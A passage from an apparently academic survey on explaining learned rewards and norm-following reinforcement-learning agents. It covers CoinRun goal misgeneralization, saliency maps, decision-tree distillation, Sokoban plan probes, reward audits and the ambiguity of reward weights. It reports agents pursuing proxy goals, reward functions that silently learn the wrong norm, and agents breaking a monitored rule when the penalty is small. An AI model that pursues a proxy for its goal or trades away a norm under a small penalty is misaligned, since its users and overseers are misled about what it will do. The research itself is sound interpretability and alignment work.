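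The practical remedy is to vary the training more. Randomising the coin's position in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the original result and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a method that doesn't need this variety in the rewarded training. The agent kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward, and went for the coin. The researchers in these experiments knew which feature to vary, but someone who has inferred a norm from demonstrations may not know which accidental regularities the demonstrations contain.

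Suppose everyone who needed help during the delivery robot's training stood next to a wall, and the robot learned to visit walls. Even if the helping component rewards only helping and has a large weight, a developer who tells users this will lead them to expect help in the middle of the room, where the robot will drive past them. The explanation would have predicted the robot's behavior correctly throughout training, so nobody would have noticed the mistake.

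### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One common method blurs one small patch at a time and measures how much the agent's action scores change. These maps are easy to produce for any agent that takes images as input, and they appear to show what the agent attends to.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested an interpretation of a saliency map from Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Trained agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and the map showed strong colour around the tunnel, as if the agent had learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the brick pattern, which moved the tunnel to the other side, and in another test they also mirrored the ball and paddle. An agent that aims at tunnels should respond to the new tunnel in much the same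 way, but the pattern of colour did not reappear around it in either test.

Atrey and colleagues also searched 90 papers and found 11 that made claims about agents based on saliency maps, 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further or more direct experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. They recommend using a map to form a hypothesis and then changing the state of the game to test it. Blurring pixels is a poor test because it produces images that the game would never show.

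In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues made a map of the critic, and it highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The experiment with the permeable wall showed that the agent was not heading for the wall, so the map would be misleading as an explanation of the agent's behaviour.

### Decision trees fitted to a policy

*Distillation* is a post-hoc explanation method that fits simple rules to a trained network. The rules often form a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as "is the nearest vase less than two cells away?" that ends in an action. Saulières lists 34 works that fit a readable model to an opaque policy, half of them using trees, and 54 that learn a readable policy from the start.

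VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, is a widely used algorithm for fitting trees. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends it to several agents, describes a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. The latest tree controls the agent for several runs.
2. The algorithm records what the network would have done in each state along the way and adds these examples to its collection.
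3. It draws a sample from the collection, favouring states in which a bad action would be costly, and fits a new tree to it.

At the end, the algorithm keeps the best tree from all rounds. Letting the tree act in step 1 addresses the problem of self-produced data. A tree trained only on the network's runs would have no guidance after a mistake led it to a situation the network never encounters.

The sampling weight of a state s is

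V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the network's policy can expect from s, and the minimum is the Q-value of the worst available action. Suppose that V is 5 in two states. In an open field the worst action still has a Q-value of 4.8, so the weight is 0.2. Beside a vase the worst action has a Q-value of −3, so the weight is 8 and VIPER draws this state forty times as often. The difficulty for an agent with several norms is that its Q-values refer to the weighted sum. If the weight on vases is small, breaking one hardly lowers the Q-value, and VIPER gives little priority to states in which a vase is at risk. The tree may then imitate the network worst in the situations that prompt the owner's question.

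Policy-gradient methods, such as the one used to train MORAL's agents, do not supply Q-values, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. This makes it more likely to sample states in which the network gives some action a probability near zero, whether or not that action would do much harm.

The resulting tree may not be readable either. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for growing trees with many nodes. People cannot work through a deep tree themselves, although a computer can always list the conditions that led to an action. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of an older method that ignores how serious each mistake is, but they still don't achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance.

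Even a short tree might not be faithful to the network, and Milani and colleagues warn that it may fail in situations the examples did not cover. For example, a tree fitted to the CoinRun agent in its training levels might well split on the coin's position, which predicts the agent's moves there as well as the wall's position does. The tree would match the network in those levels but wrongly suggest that the agent seeks the coin. Training a tree as the policy from the start avoids this problem, but the designer has to accept whatever performance a tree can reach.

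### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues looked for an explanation in their agent's network. The agent had trained on 250 million moves and solved 97.3 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. It had no built-in model of the game or search procedure, so it was unclear whether it planned or relied on learned reactions. The researchers guessed that the network might represent a plan square by square, recording whether the agent would later push a box off each square and in which direction.

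To check, they trained *probes*, very simple classifiers, to predict these future pushes from the 32 numbers that a layer stores for a square. A probe has only 160 parameters, too few to work out a solution by itself. In the middle layer, when the probe predicted a push in a particular direction, it was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and it found a similar share of all such pushes. A probe that received only the visible contents of the square found none of the upward, downward or leftward pushes.

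A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the stored numbers in levels with a short and a long solution. They added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, this made the agent walk the long way round in 90 to 99 per cent of cases and push a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent of cases for walking and 4 to 32 per cent for pushing a box. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move. For this agent, an explanation that cites an intended route can be faithful, and a developer can check it.

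Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of their network by hand and identified 59 that record the future paths of boxes or of the agent. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference. They also found that the network builds a plan by extending paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and cancels the last few moves. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained.

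This is far more than a saliency map or a fitted tree can show, but it took a lot of manual work, even on a small network, and 21 channels remain unlabelled. Sokoban also suits the method because the network's memory has a place for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues doubt that other kinds of agent store their plans so conveniently. Delivery is also a grid world, so searching MORAL's policy for plans seems feasible. The search would show where the robot plans to go, but it might not show how the network weighed making a delivery against helping a person in need, since a Sokoban agent has no norms to weigh against its task.

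The analysis found one discrepancy between the reward and what the network computes. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step in Taufeeque and colleagues' version of the game, but the network's path channels do not record path length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and the network tends to choose the path that connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the discrepancy benign, but they used it to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. A developer who explained the agent's short routes by the step penalty would correctly describe the training but not how the network chooses between paths.

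## Finding out what a learned reward function rewards

In Sokoban, a developer can read the step penalty and compare it with what the agent does. With a learned norm reward, the only description is a name such as "help", which a researcher chose because the demonstrations were supposed to show helping.

### What the label leaves out

In MORAL's Delivery world, both experts avoid vases, so the learned reward components called "help" and "clean" each also penalise breaking them. Vases have no separate component or weight.

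Peschl and colleagues regard this as an advantage. When the experts agree on a norm, the agent learns it without feedback, so the questions to the user can focus on the points where the experts differ. But it makes the agent harder to explain. Suppose "help" gives 1 point for each person helped, "clean" gives 1 point for each tile cleaned, and each subtracts 0.5 for a broken vase. With a weight of 0.6 on deliveries and 0.2 on each learned component, breaking a vase subtracts 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, a third of what a delivery adds. If the owner raises the weight on deliveries to 0.8 and lowers the other two to 0.1, breaking a vase subtracts 0.1 points, an eighth of what a delivery adds. The owner wanted more deliveries and less helping and cleaning, but the change also weakened the robot's incentive to avoid breaking vases, and the owner could not have seen this from the list of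 weights.

A reward function can also lack a norm that its designer wanted it to contain. For comparison, Peschl and colleagues trained a single reward function for Delivery on choices between pairs of runs, without demonstrations. They tried three balances, and in the two that favoured helping or cleaning, the function did not learn the norm about vases. They suspect that the pairs seldom included runs with few broken vases, so the choices contained little information about vases.

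### Rewards tied to the states of their training

A label may also be right in some situations and wrong in others. New policies trained on MORAL's finished reward functions performed worse, which Peschl and colleagues take as a sign that the learned rewards are "entangled" with the states that the imitating policy visited.

The way MORAL learns its rewards makes this plausible. The discriminator only compares the expert's steps with those of the imitating policy. Late in training the two behave much alike, so the last adjustments concern a narrow range of situations, and nothing keeps the reward function sensible outside it. A new policy that starts from random behaviour spends much of its time outside that range, where it may get high scores for behaviour unrelated to the norm. MORAL's combined policy is also a new policy trained on these functions, so it runs the same risk.

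The statement "this component rewards helping" is incomplete unless it specifies the range of states in which it holds. Checking it only on the demonstrations would be too lenient, because the learned reward function fits best there. Users need to know whether it holds in the states that the combined policy reaches.

A developer can respond in two ways. One is to keep the neural network and audit it, which works on existing reward functions and does not restrict what they can represent. The other is to learn the reward function in a form that people can read, so that a second norm is visible even if nobody suspected it. Using a readable form may reduce performance.

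### Auditing a reward network

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue that the reward function is worth examining before the policy because goals are often simpler than the means of reaching them. They borrow an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city cannot predict each turn but can predict where they will end up. Examining the reward function can also show whether an agent behaves badly because of that function or because training failed to find a good policy for it.

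The first test used an 11-by-11 grid with a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent earned 1 for moving onto the goal and 0 for any other step. A network learned to predict this reward from the images before and after each step in runs by an expert policy. It was trained on the correct reward values, which should be much easier than learning from people, whose answers are noisy.

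Calculating the reward correctly requires both images, because the agent covers the goal in the second and only the first shows where the goal was. Michaud and colleagues computed a saliency map from gradients, which measure how much the predicted reward would change if a pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The map showed that the prediction depended almost entirely on the second image. They guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible in that image and 1 if none is, a shortcut that ignores the first image.

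They then tested the guess on images built by hand. With the goal removed, the network's output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With a goal in each corner and the agent standing on one of them, the output was close to 0. With many goals on the grid, it was negative. The function penalised visible goals, even though the description "rewards reaching the goal" would have fitted the training data well.

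The mistake did little harm in a world that always had two goals. The network's outputs were quite different from the true rewards, at about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. But reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one, and policies trained on the faulty function earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the correct one. Michaud and colleagues conclude that existing methods can detect when a reward function's output changes but cannot predict whether behaviour will change with it. They add that behaviour would change if the grid contained an object that deleted all goals, because the agent would head for that object.

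The submarine game Seaquest gave a similar result. Michaud and colleagues blurred one patch of the screen at a time and found that the predicted reward depended most on the score display. The display changes at the moment a point is scored, so the network could predict the reward from the display alone. In Breakout, where the display lags by one step, the predicted reward depended most on the ball. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became noisy.

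Part of Atrey and colleagues' criticism of saliency maps for policies doesn't apply to these maps, because the researchers used them to form a guess and then tested it. The same test would be easy in Delivery, where the network's input has a separate layer for each type of object. An auditor could take a step in which the agent moves onto a vase, delete the vase from the input, and compare the output of the "help" component with and without the vase. A clear difference in a few such pairs would expose the unnamed norm. But the auditor has to think of vases first, and making inputs by hand takes time.

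### Counterfactual trajectories

A search algorithm can look for revealing comparisons instead. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) defines an explanation as two short stretches of behaviour and the average reward that the function gives to each. Both start in the same state, but one comes from a recorded run and the other, the counterfactual, follows different actions. In the paper's example, a car gets +4 for driving straight ahead and +2 for swerving towards the other lane. The +4 means little on its own, but the pair suggests that the function penalises swerving. For the "help" component, a useful pair would be one path across a vase and one around it, with nobody to help on either.

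Comparing stretches of behaviour has two advantages over editing single images. The counterfactual is always possible, because the algorithm produces it by taking actions in the environment, and it can show the effect of a multi-step plan.

Most possible pairs are uninformative, so the algorithm has to rank them. Wehner and colleagues adapted six criteria from research on explanations. They rescale each criterion to between 0 and 1 and take a weighted sum. The last column of the table gives the weights that worked best in their tests.

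| Criterion | What it favours | How the algorithm measures it | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | a clear difference in reward | absolute difference between the two average rewards | 0.98 |
| Proximity | similar behaviour | distance between positions, actions and objects in the two stretches | 0.98 |
| Sparsity | little to compare | combined length of the two stretches | 0.85 |
| Diversity | something new | difference from earlier explanations in length, starting time and direction | 0.58 |
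| State importance | decisive moments | how strongly the policy prefers some actions in the first state | 0.53 |
| Realism | behaviour the agent might show | counterfactual reward minus original reward | 0.30 |

The right weights depend on who receives the explanation, so Wehner and colleagues propose a calibration phase in which the developer tries random sets of weights and keeps the set whose explanations a particular user learns the most from.

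The search adapts a method that game-playing programs use to look ahead. It treats every state of the recorded run as a possible starting point and builds a counterfactual from there, one action at a time. To choose each action, it goes through these steps ten times:

1. It selects a partial counterfactual, giving preference to those that have scored well or that it has rarely tried.
2. It extends this by one action.
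3. It continues with random actions, with a 35 per cent chance of stopping at each step.
4. It scores the resulting pair on the six criteria and uses the score to update its estimates for the actions that led there.

The algorithm then fixes the action with the best estimate and moves on to the next action. After covering all the starting points, it keeps the pair with the highest score. Wehner and colleagues compared it with random counterfactuals and with a simpler algorithm, which departs from the recorded run for three steps and then follows the agent's policy.

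They tested all three algorithms on a reward function for a version of MORAL's Emergency world with seven people and some obstacles. They had learned this function by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, as in MORAL, from 1,000 demonstrations by a trained program. In place of a human reader, they trained a neural network on 800 explanations, described by 46 hand-made features such as the time spent using an item. The network learned to predict the average reward of each of an explanation's two stretches and the difference between them. The researchers then measured the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards on 600 new explanations, 200 from each algorithm.

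*Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023), the thesis behind the paper, reports that the stand-in reached a correlation of 0.60 for single rewards and 0.59 for differences after training on explanations from the full search. The correlations were 0.51 and 0.53 with the simpler algorithm, and 0.31 and 0.15 with random counterfactuals. The full search gave the highest correlations but was also the slowest of the three methods, at about 15 seconds per explanation.

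A correlation of 0.6 leaves almost two thirds of the variation in rewards unexplained. The stand-in's correlations were far higher on new explanations from the algorithm that supplied its training examples, so much of what it learned applied only to cases like those it was trained on. Wehner and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including too few examples and features that miss important details. They also found that the reward function itself was noisy, giving different rewards to situations that look alike. If the noise is really part of the function, no simple description of it can be accurate.

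The results do not carry over directly to people. Nobody will study 800 explanations, although Wehner hopes people would need fewer because they learn faster from a handful of examples. The best weights may also differ. A high weight on sparsity did not generally help the network, and the best set may have had one only by chance, since the researchers tried just 30 sets. People can compare only a few features at a time, so they would probably benefit more from short examples.

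The method is also poorly suited to finding entangled rewards. It discards actions that the policy would take with a probability of 0.3 per cent or less, and the stretches it produced averaged under three steps, so its counterfactuals stay close to the agent's usual behaviour. In this experiment the policy was trained alongside the reward function, so the counterfactuals also stay close to the states where the function is most reliable. To learn how a component behaves in other states, an auditor would have to start from runs by a different policy, such as MORAL's combined one.

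### Rewards in the form of a tree

The alternative is a reward function that needs no audit because people can read it. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn one as a decision tree. The trees in the previous section end in actions, whereas these end in rewards. For the delivery robot, a tree for the "help" component might have two questions and three endings, or leaves:

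- Is the robot on a vase? If so, the reward is −1.
- If not, is it helping a person? If so, the reward is +1, otherwise 0.

A ten-step run with two steps spent helping, one on a vase and seven doing other things scores 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. The second norm is visible in the −1, whatever the component is called.

Bewley and Lecue fit such a tree to people's choices between pairs of runs. The algorithm first gives each run an overall score that accounts for the choices as well as possible. It uses Thurstone's model, an older relative of the Bradley-Terry model that assumes a bell curve for errors of judgment. It then has to work out which steps earned the score, and with no information about this it spreads the score evenly over the run. The reward at a leaf is the average of these equal shares over all the steps that fall into it:

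r = Σ nᵢ(μᵢ/T) / Σ nᵢ

Here μᵢ is the score of run i, T is the number of steps in a run, and nᵢ is the number of steps in run i that belong to the leaf. Suppose two runs of ten steps have scores of +5 and −5, so each step counts for +0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second. The robot is on a vase for one step in the first run and three in the second. The leaf for vases then gets (1 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.5)) / 4 = −0.25.

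The algorithm grows the tree by trying every available question at every leaf and keeping the one that most reduces the errors in these averages. It then cuts the tree back step by step and picks the size with the best score, which is how well the tree predicts people's choices minus a small penalty for each leaf.

The even spreading is a weak point. In the example, the second run may have scored badly only because the robot ignored everyone who needed help. The leaf would still be negative, even if the vases had nothing to do with the score.

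Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks, using about 600 comparisons for each, which take a person roughly an hour. They measured success against agents trained on each task's original, hand-written reward, so their results do not show how trees compare with neural reward functions. When a program made the comparisons according to the original reward, the agents trained on trees did as well as those trained on that reward on two tasks and slightly worse on the other two. When 62 people made the comparisons, the results were nearly as good for balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, but the method failed on a maze and on a driving task called RoboCar.

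In RoboCar, a car should drive to a goal whose position varies. The learned tree sensibly gives a reward of 0.61 per step for being very close to the goal and 0.05 for being fairly close. Farther away, it penalises the car for leaving a narrow corridor around its starting line. Inside the corridor, it rewards the car with 0.25 per step for having the goal behind it, more than about 125 degrees to one side. The car always started facing right and reached the goal most easily when the goal was also to the right, so most of the successful runs went straight ahead. The algorithm wrongly treated driving straight ahead, a common feature of successful runs, as the reason people preferred them.

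Bewley and Lecue also used the leaves to summarise individual runs. In one run, the car spent 104 of 200 steps very close to the goal and earned about 63 points by the tree's values. In another, the goal was behind the car for all 200 steps, and the car earned about 51 points for driving away from it. Both runs were in the top tenth by learned reward. A neural reward function would have given the developer only the two totals, with no way to break them down.

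A tree can also help someone correct the reward function. In another experiment, one person gave answers while the agent was learning to land the spacecraft. The first tree rewarded a low altitude at any speed, and the agent crashed. Bewley and Lecue then spread the same number of answers over a longer stretch of training, so that the person could react to what the agent was learning. The new tree penalised fast descent, and the landings became softer.

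### Trees that learn from images

Bewley and Lecue's trees need inputs that already have a meaning, such as the distance to the goal. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, remove this requirement by training the questions themselves. In a differentiable tree, a question has no definite answer. Each branching point sends the input x to the left with probability

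p = σ(β(w·x + b))

and to the right with probability 1 − p. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, training adjusts the numbers w and b, and a larger β makes the decision sharper. The reward is the average over all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. Small changes in w and b therefore change the reward smoothly, so the whole tree can learn from people's choices through the Bradley-Terry model, as a neural reward function does. The designer still has to specify the possible rewards in advance, either as a list or as a minimum and a maximum.

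The averaging makes the tree harder to read. Suppose a state reaches a leaf worth −1 with probability 0.6 and a leaf worth +1 with probability 0.4. The averaged reward is −0.2, which no single leaf explains. Kalra and Brown can also use only the most probable leaf, which gives −1 and a clear path through the tree. They found that agents learn better from the smoother average, while people need the simpler version. If a developer trained the agent on the average but showed users the single path, the explanation would not match the training.

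Kalra and Brown's clearest example is CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track and has to balance a pole. The preferred runs kept the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for longer. They trained a tree with three branching points and four leaves on runs of random behaviour. The tree rewarded small pole angles but had no clear boundary for the cart's position. In the random runs, the pole usually fell long before the cart left the permitted range, so the choices between runs gave almost no information about position.

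An agent trained on this tree performed about as well as one trained on a neural reward function, as long as the cart started near the centre. Its behaviour from those starting positions would not have revealed the missing norm, so Kalra and Brown call the problem a silent misalignment. This is better evidence for readable rewards than RoboCar, where poor performance had already revealed the failure. However, the researchers knew what to look for because they had written the rule that produced the preferences.

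Kalra and Brown also trained trees on images from small grid worlds and Atari games, and report that the resulting agents often performed comparably to those trained on neural reward functions. But with complex images, each branching point contains a small neural network, and the test it applies can no longer be put into words. Kalra and Brown order example images by how likely they are to go left, and people have to infer the test from them. This is again a post-hoc explanation, with the same risk that people will guess something plausible but wrong.

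### Norms as rules

Scoring each step separately does not capture some norms. For example, whether the robot must report a broken vase depends on what it did earlier, and a ban on entering the bedroom may no longer apply when someone inside calls for help. A rule in a logical language can express both norms. Wehner mentions methods that learn a reward as a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. Wehner counts these methods among the more readable alternatives to neural reward functions.

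Learned rules handle apparent norm violations differently from learned scores. Suppose everyone avoids vases, except one person who drives over a vase to reach an injured neighbour. A learned score may then penalise breaking vases slightly less in general. A method that learns rules can keep the ban and add an exception for emergencies, which a developer can show to the user. But one case is weak evidence for an exception, and the person may have been careless.

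A designer can also impose a rule instead of learning it. In a design called a *restraining bolt*, a monitor outside the agent follows each run, checks it against a temporal formula and adds rewards or penalties to the task reward. Even if the policy is a deep network, a developer can still quote the norm. But a well-trained agent will break the rule if the penalty is small compared with what it gains by doing so. An accurate explanation therefore has to give the size of the penalty along with the rule.

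### What each method needs in advance

A tree like Bewley and Lecue's can only test quantities that the designer has supplied, so it can't contain a rule about vases unless one of those quantities detects them. Without one, the algorithm will use the best available substitute. If most vases stand near the living-room wall, the tree may penalise being close to that wall. The tree would be just as easy to read, but the reader would learn the wrong norm.

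Auditing still requires named features. A saliency map can be produced without them, but someone has to recognise what the coloured pixels show. The search for counterfactual trajectories needs a list of objects to judge whether two stretches of behaviour are similar. Wehner and colleagues note that it also has to return the environment to earlier states. This is easy in a simulation but often impossible with a real robot.

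Delivery meets all these requirements because it is a simulation whose input already separates people, tiles and vases. A household robot with a camera does not, since its designer would first have to train a network to recognise vases. A tree with the leaf "on a vase: −1" would then be only as reliable as that network. If the network also mistakes umbrella stands for vases, the robot will avoid those too, and a reader could not tell this from the tree.

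## What a learned weight says and does not say

Suppose an audit has shown that the delivery robot's "help" component gives one point for each person helped and responds to nothing else, and that the task reward gives one point for each package delivered. A user could still misread the weights on these components. For example, the robot could learn policy A, which delivers 6 packages and helps 2 people in an average run, or policy B, which delivers 3 and helps 6 people.

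### Weights, units and exchange rates

Let w be the weight on deliveries and 1 − w the weight on helping. The policies then score

A: 6w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 4w

B: 3w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 3w

A scores higher than B when the delivery weight w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. If A and B are the only candidates, a robot with a weight of 0.6 behaves exactly like one with a weight of 0.95. A robot with a weight of 0.55 makes half as many deliveries as either of those robots but helps three times as many people.

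The same thing happened in MORAL's Emergency world when Peschl and colleagues trained policies for a range of weights on tending the fire and saving people. They left the higher fire weights out of their plot because these all led to the same trivial solution. A user who lowered such a weight slightly would see no change and might conclude it has no effect.

A weight's effect also depends on the unit of its component. At equal weights, B wins by 4.5 to 4. If the designer instead gives half a point for each person helped, the weights are still equal, but A wins by 3.5 to 3 and the threshold drops from 0.57 to 0.4. The statement "deliveries and helping have equal weight" is true of the robot before and after this change, although its behavior differs.

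The exchange rate depends on both the weight and the units of the rewards. When both rewards are one point, a delivery adds w to the score and helping a person adds 1 − w, so helping one person is worth (1 − w)/w deliveries. That is one delivery at w = 0.5 and a quarter of a delivery at w = 0.8. If the designer halves the help reward and doubles its weight relative to deliveries, the exchange rate and the behaviour stay the same.

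People's choices put limits on the exchange rate. Someone who prefers A to B accepts helping four fewer people in return for three more deliveries, so they value helping one person at less than 0.75 of a delivery. The rate could still be 0.7 or 0.1. If they also prefer A to a run with seven deliveries and nobody helped, then they value helping two people more than one delivery. The exchange rate must then be between 0.5 and 0.75, and w between 0.57 and 0.67.

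### Preferences that no weights can express

Policy C delivers 4.2 packages and helps 3.8 people on average. It is Pareto-optimal among the three, since A helps fewer people and B delivers less. But C scores higher than A only when w is below 0.5 and higher than B only when w is above 0.65, so C is not the highest-scoring policy at any weight.

Tossing a coin before each run to choose between A and B would beat C on average, with 4.5 deliveries and 4 people helped. But the robot would neglect either the packages or the people each day, so a user who wants a reasonable amount of both every day may prefer C.

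Preference learning does not handle such a user well. Suppose the user compares C with A and C with B equally often and always chooses C. If the weights have to add up to 1, the Bradley-Terry model fits these answers best with a delivery weight of about 0.55. At that weight, B scores 4.35, A scores 4.20 and C scores 4.02, so the robot would follow B, a policy the user has rejected every time. More answers of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.55 more precise. A developer can detect the problem by comparing the model's predictions with the actual answers, because at 0.55 the model predicts that the user will choose C in fewer than half of the comparisons.

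A weighted sum also implies that the exchange rate never changes, so the sixth person helped counts as much as the first. In *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) point out that human preferences tend not to be linear, and that the weights are difficult to interpret even in a simple weighted sum. Their method, which searches for good designs rather than training an agent, learns a decision tree from comparisons. For the delivery robot, such a tree could give its highest value to runs with at least four deliveries and three people helped, which would suit the user who likes C.

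A readable tree can still mislead. In one test, Quadt and colleagues looked for a car design that was light and protected its passengers in a crash. After twelve answers from a simulated decision-maker, the tree's best region contained cars with little intrusion into the cabin, gentle deceleration and a weight of at least 1,676 kilograms. The weight rule looks like a preference for heavy cars, although the goal was a light one. Quadt and colleagues explain that extra weight allows lower intrusion or deceleration.

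Weighted sums also have theoretical support. Peschl adapts a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to show that a policy is Pareto-optimal for a group of experts exactly when some set of weights makes it the best one. He calls the theorem's assumptions rather strong. They include that the Pareto front has no gaps like the one around C, and that the experts have similar knowledge of how the environment works. If one expert thinks that most people in need will recover without help and another thinks they won't, fixed weights may not be enough, because the combination would have to depend on whose beliefs turn out to be true.

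### What demonstrations leave open

In the example, each component had a known unit, but a component learned from demonstrations does not. Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, and they can differ in scale. Halving every value of the "help" component does not change the best policy for helping, so demonstrations by a perfect helper fit both versions equally well. But when the component is added to the one for deliveries, halving it can change the robot's choice from B to A.

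MORAL's model of an imperfect expert determines the scale in principle, but the scale then depends on how consistent the expert is. Suppose two runs differ only in that one helps an extra person. If the expert chooses this run nine times as often as the other, the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 9, or 2.2. If the expert chooses it 99 times as often, the difference is 4.6. The more consistent expert therefore produces a component with about twice the scale, even if both experts care equally about helping.

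In practice, Peschl found that a slight change in the demonstrations could lead to a very different reward scale, which made a weight tuned for one learned reward function useless for the next. He concludes that people can interpret only the relative values a learned reward function gives to different steps, so users cannot specify the weights directly.

Another ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add a certain kind of term to any reward function without changing which policies are best. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state, and adds

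γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. Over a whole run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounting makes the two cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of the run, only −Φ(first state) remains, which is the same for every policy. Suppose the potential is 1 when the robot is next to a person and 0 elsewhere. The robot then gains almost a point for approaching someone and loses a point for leaving. A developer who looked at single steps would report that the component rewards approaching people, although the added term gives the robot no reason to do so.

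Potential shaping does not affect the robot's trade-offs, because a weighted sum of potential-shaping terms is itself a potential-shaping term. In 2023, Skalse and colleagues examined more generally which ambiguities in the reward function remain for different kinds of data, even when the data is unlimited, and which uses of the reward function those ambiguities affect. Combining several norms in one agent is a demanding use, because an ambiguity that is harmless within one component may affect the sum.

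Peschl describes a case where this could happen. If the demonstrators always help everyone, the learned component may give a reward for each person or a single reward once everyone has been helped. Suppose there are six people and the single reward is worth 6 points. B still earns 6 points for helping, but A and C earn nothing for helping if they never reach all six people. The threshold between A and B rises from 0.57 to 0.67, and A is better than C on deliveries and equal on helping. Helping one person no longer has a fixed exchange rate, because helping the first five adds nothing unless the robot also reaches the sixth.

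### What comparisons leave open

Some methods try to learn the objectives themselves from people's comparisons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies what can be learned from such comparisons. People shown two runs can say that one is better, that both are equally good, or that the runs cannot be compared because each is better in some respect. Other methods often discard the last kind of answer, but Drago and colleagues use it as evidence of conflict between objectives.

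Their model first calculates how much better or worse run A is than run B on each of d objectives. It then gives each possible answer a score:

- "A is better" scores half the sum of these differences, and "B is better" scores minus that amount.
- "Equally good" scores a constant α.
- "Cannot be compared" scores γ × spread + β, where the spread is √d times the standard deviation of the differences.

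An answer's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials for all four answers. Suppose A and B differ by 3 on deliveries and −4 on helping. The sum of the differences is −1 and their spread is 4.95. Here γ measures sensitivity to conflict and is not a discount factor. If α and γ are 0.5 and β is 0, the probability of "cannot be compared" is about 75 per cent.

Only the sum and the spread affect the answers, so comparisons cannot reveal a change to the objectives that preserves both for every pair of runs. Drago and colleagues prove that the sum of the objectives can always be recovered. With two objectives, however, the data do not determine which is which or how large the conflict between them is. Suppose the learned objectives give A the values (5, 3) and B the values (3.75, 5.25). The sums are correct, and doubling γ compensates for the spread being half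 its true size. The robot then switches from B to A at a weight of 0.64 instead of 0.57.

With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations and reflections also fit the data equally well. To see how a rotation affects the names of norms, suppose that policy A breaks two vases and policy B breaks none. The table shows the original objectives and their values after a half-turn that preserves their sum. Each new value is two thirds of the policy's total, minus the old value.

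| Objective | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| People helped | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Vases broken, counted negatively | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Rotated objective 1 | −2 | 3 | −5 |
| Rotated objective 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rotated objective 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The differences add up to −3 in both versions, and their squares add up to 29, so the spread is also the same. But each rotated objective is a mixture of all three original objectives. The first, for example, is two thirds of helping plus two thirds of the vase score minus a third of deliveries. If a researcher names the rotated objectives "deliveries", "helping" and "vases", every comparison between A and B is wrong. A appears to deliver less than B, help more people and treat vases equally well.

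An error in the learned objectives also distorts the weights placed on them. If a user gives the rotated objectives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the robot behaves as if the true weights were 0.07 for deliveries and 0.47 each for helping and vases. Raising the first weight to 0.8 and lowering the others to 0.1 makes the true weight on deliveries negative, so the robot would avoid delivering packages. Equal weights are safe because the sum of the learned objectives is always correct. For three objectives, Drago and colleagues prove that the resulting policies are Pareto-optimal if the weights are close enough to equal.

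The theorem requires that people answer as the model assumes and that the researchers know the number of objectives in advance. MORAL avoids the problem of rotations by learning each component from a separate set of demonstrations and using comparisons only to learn the weights. The name "help" then refers to a known set of demonstrations, though the component learned from them may also contain an unnamed norm about vases.

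### Dividing by the expert's return

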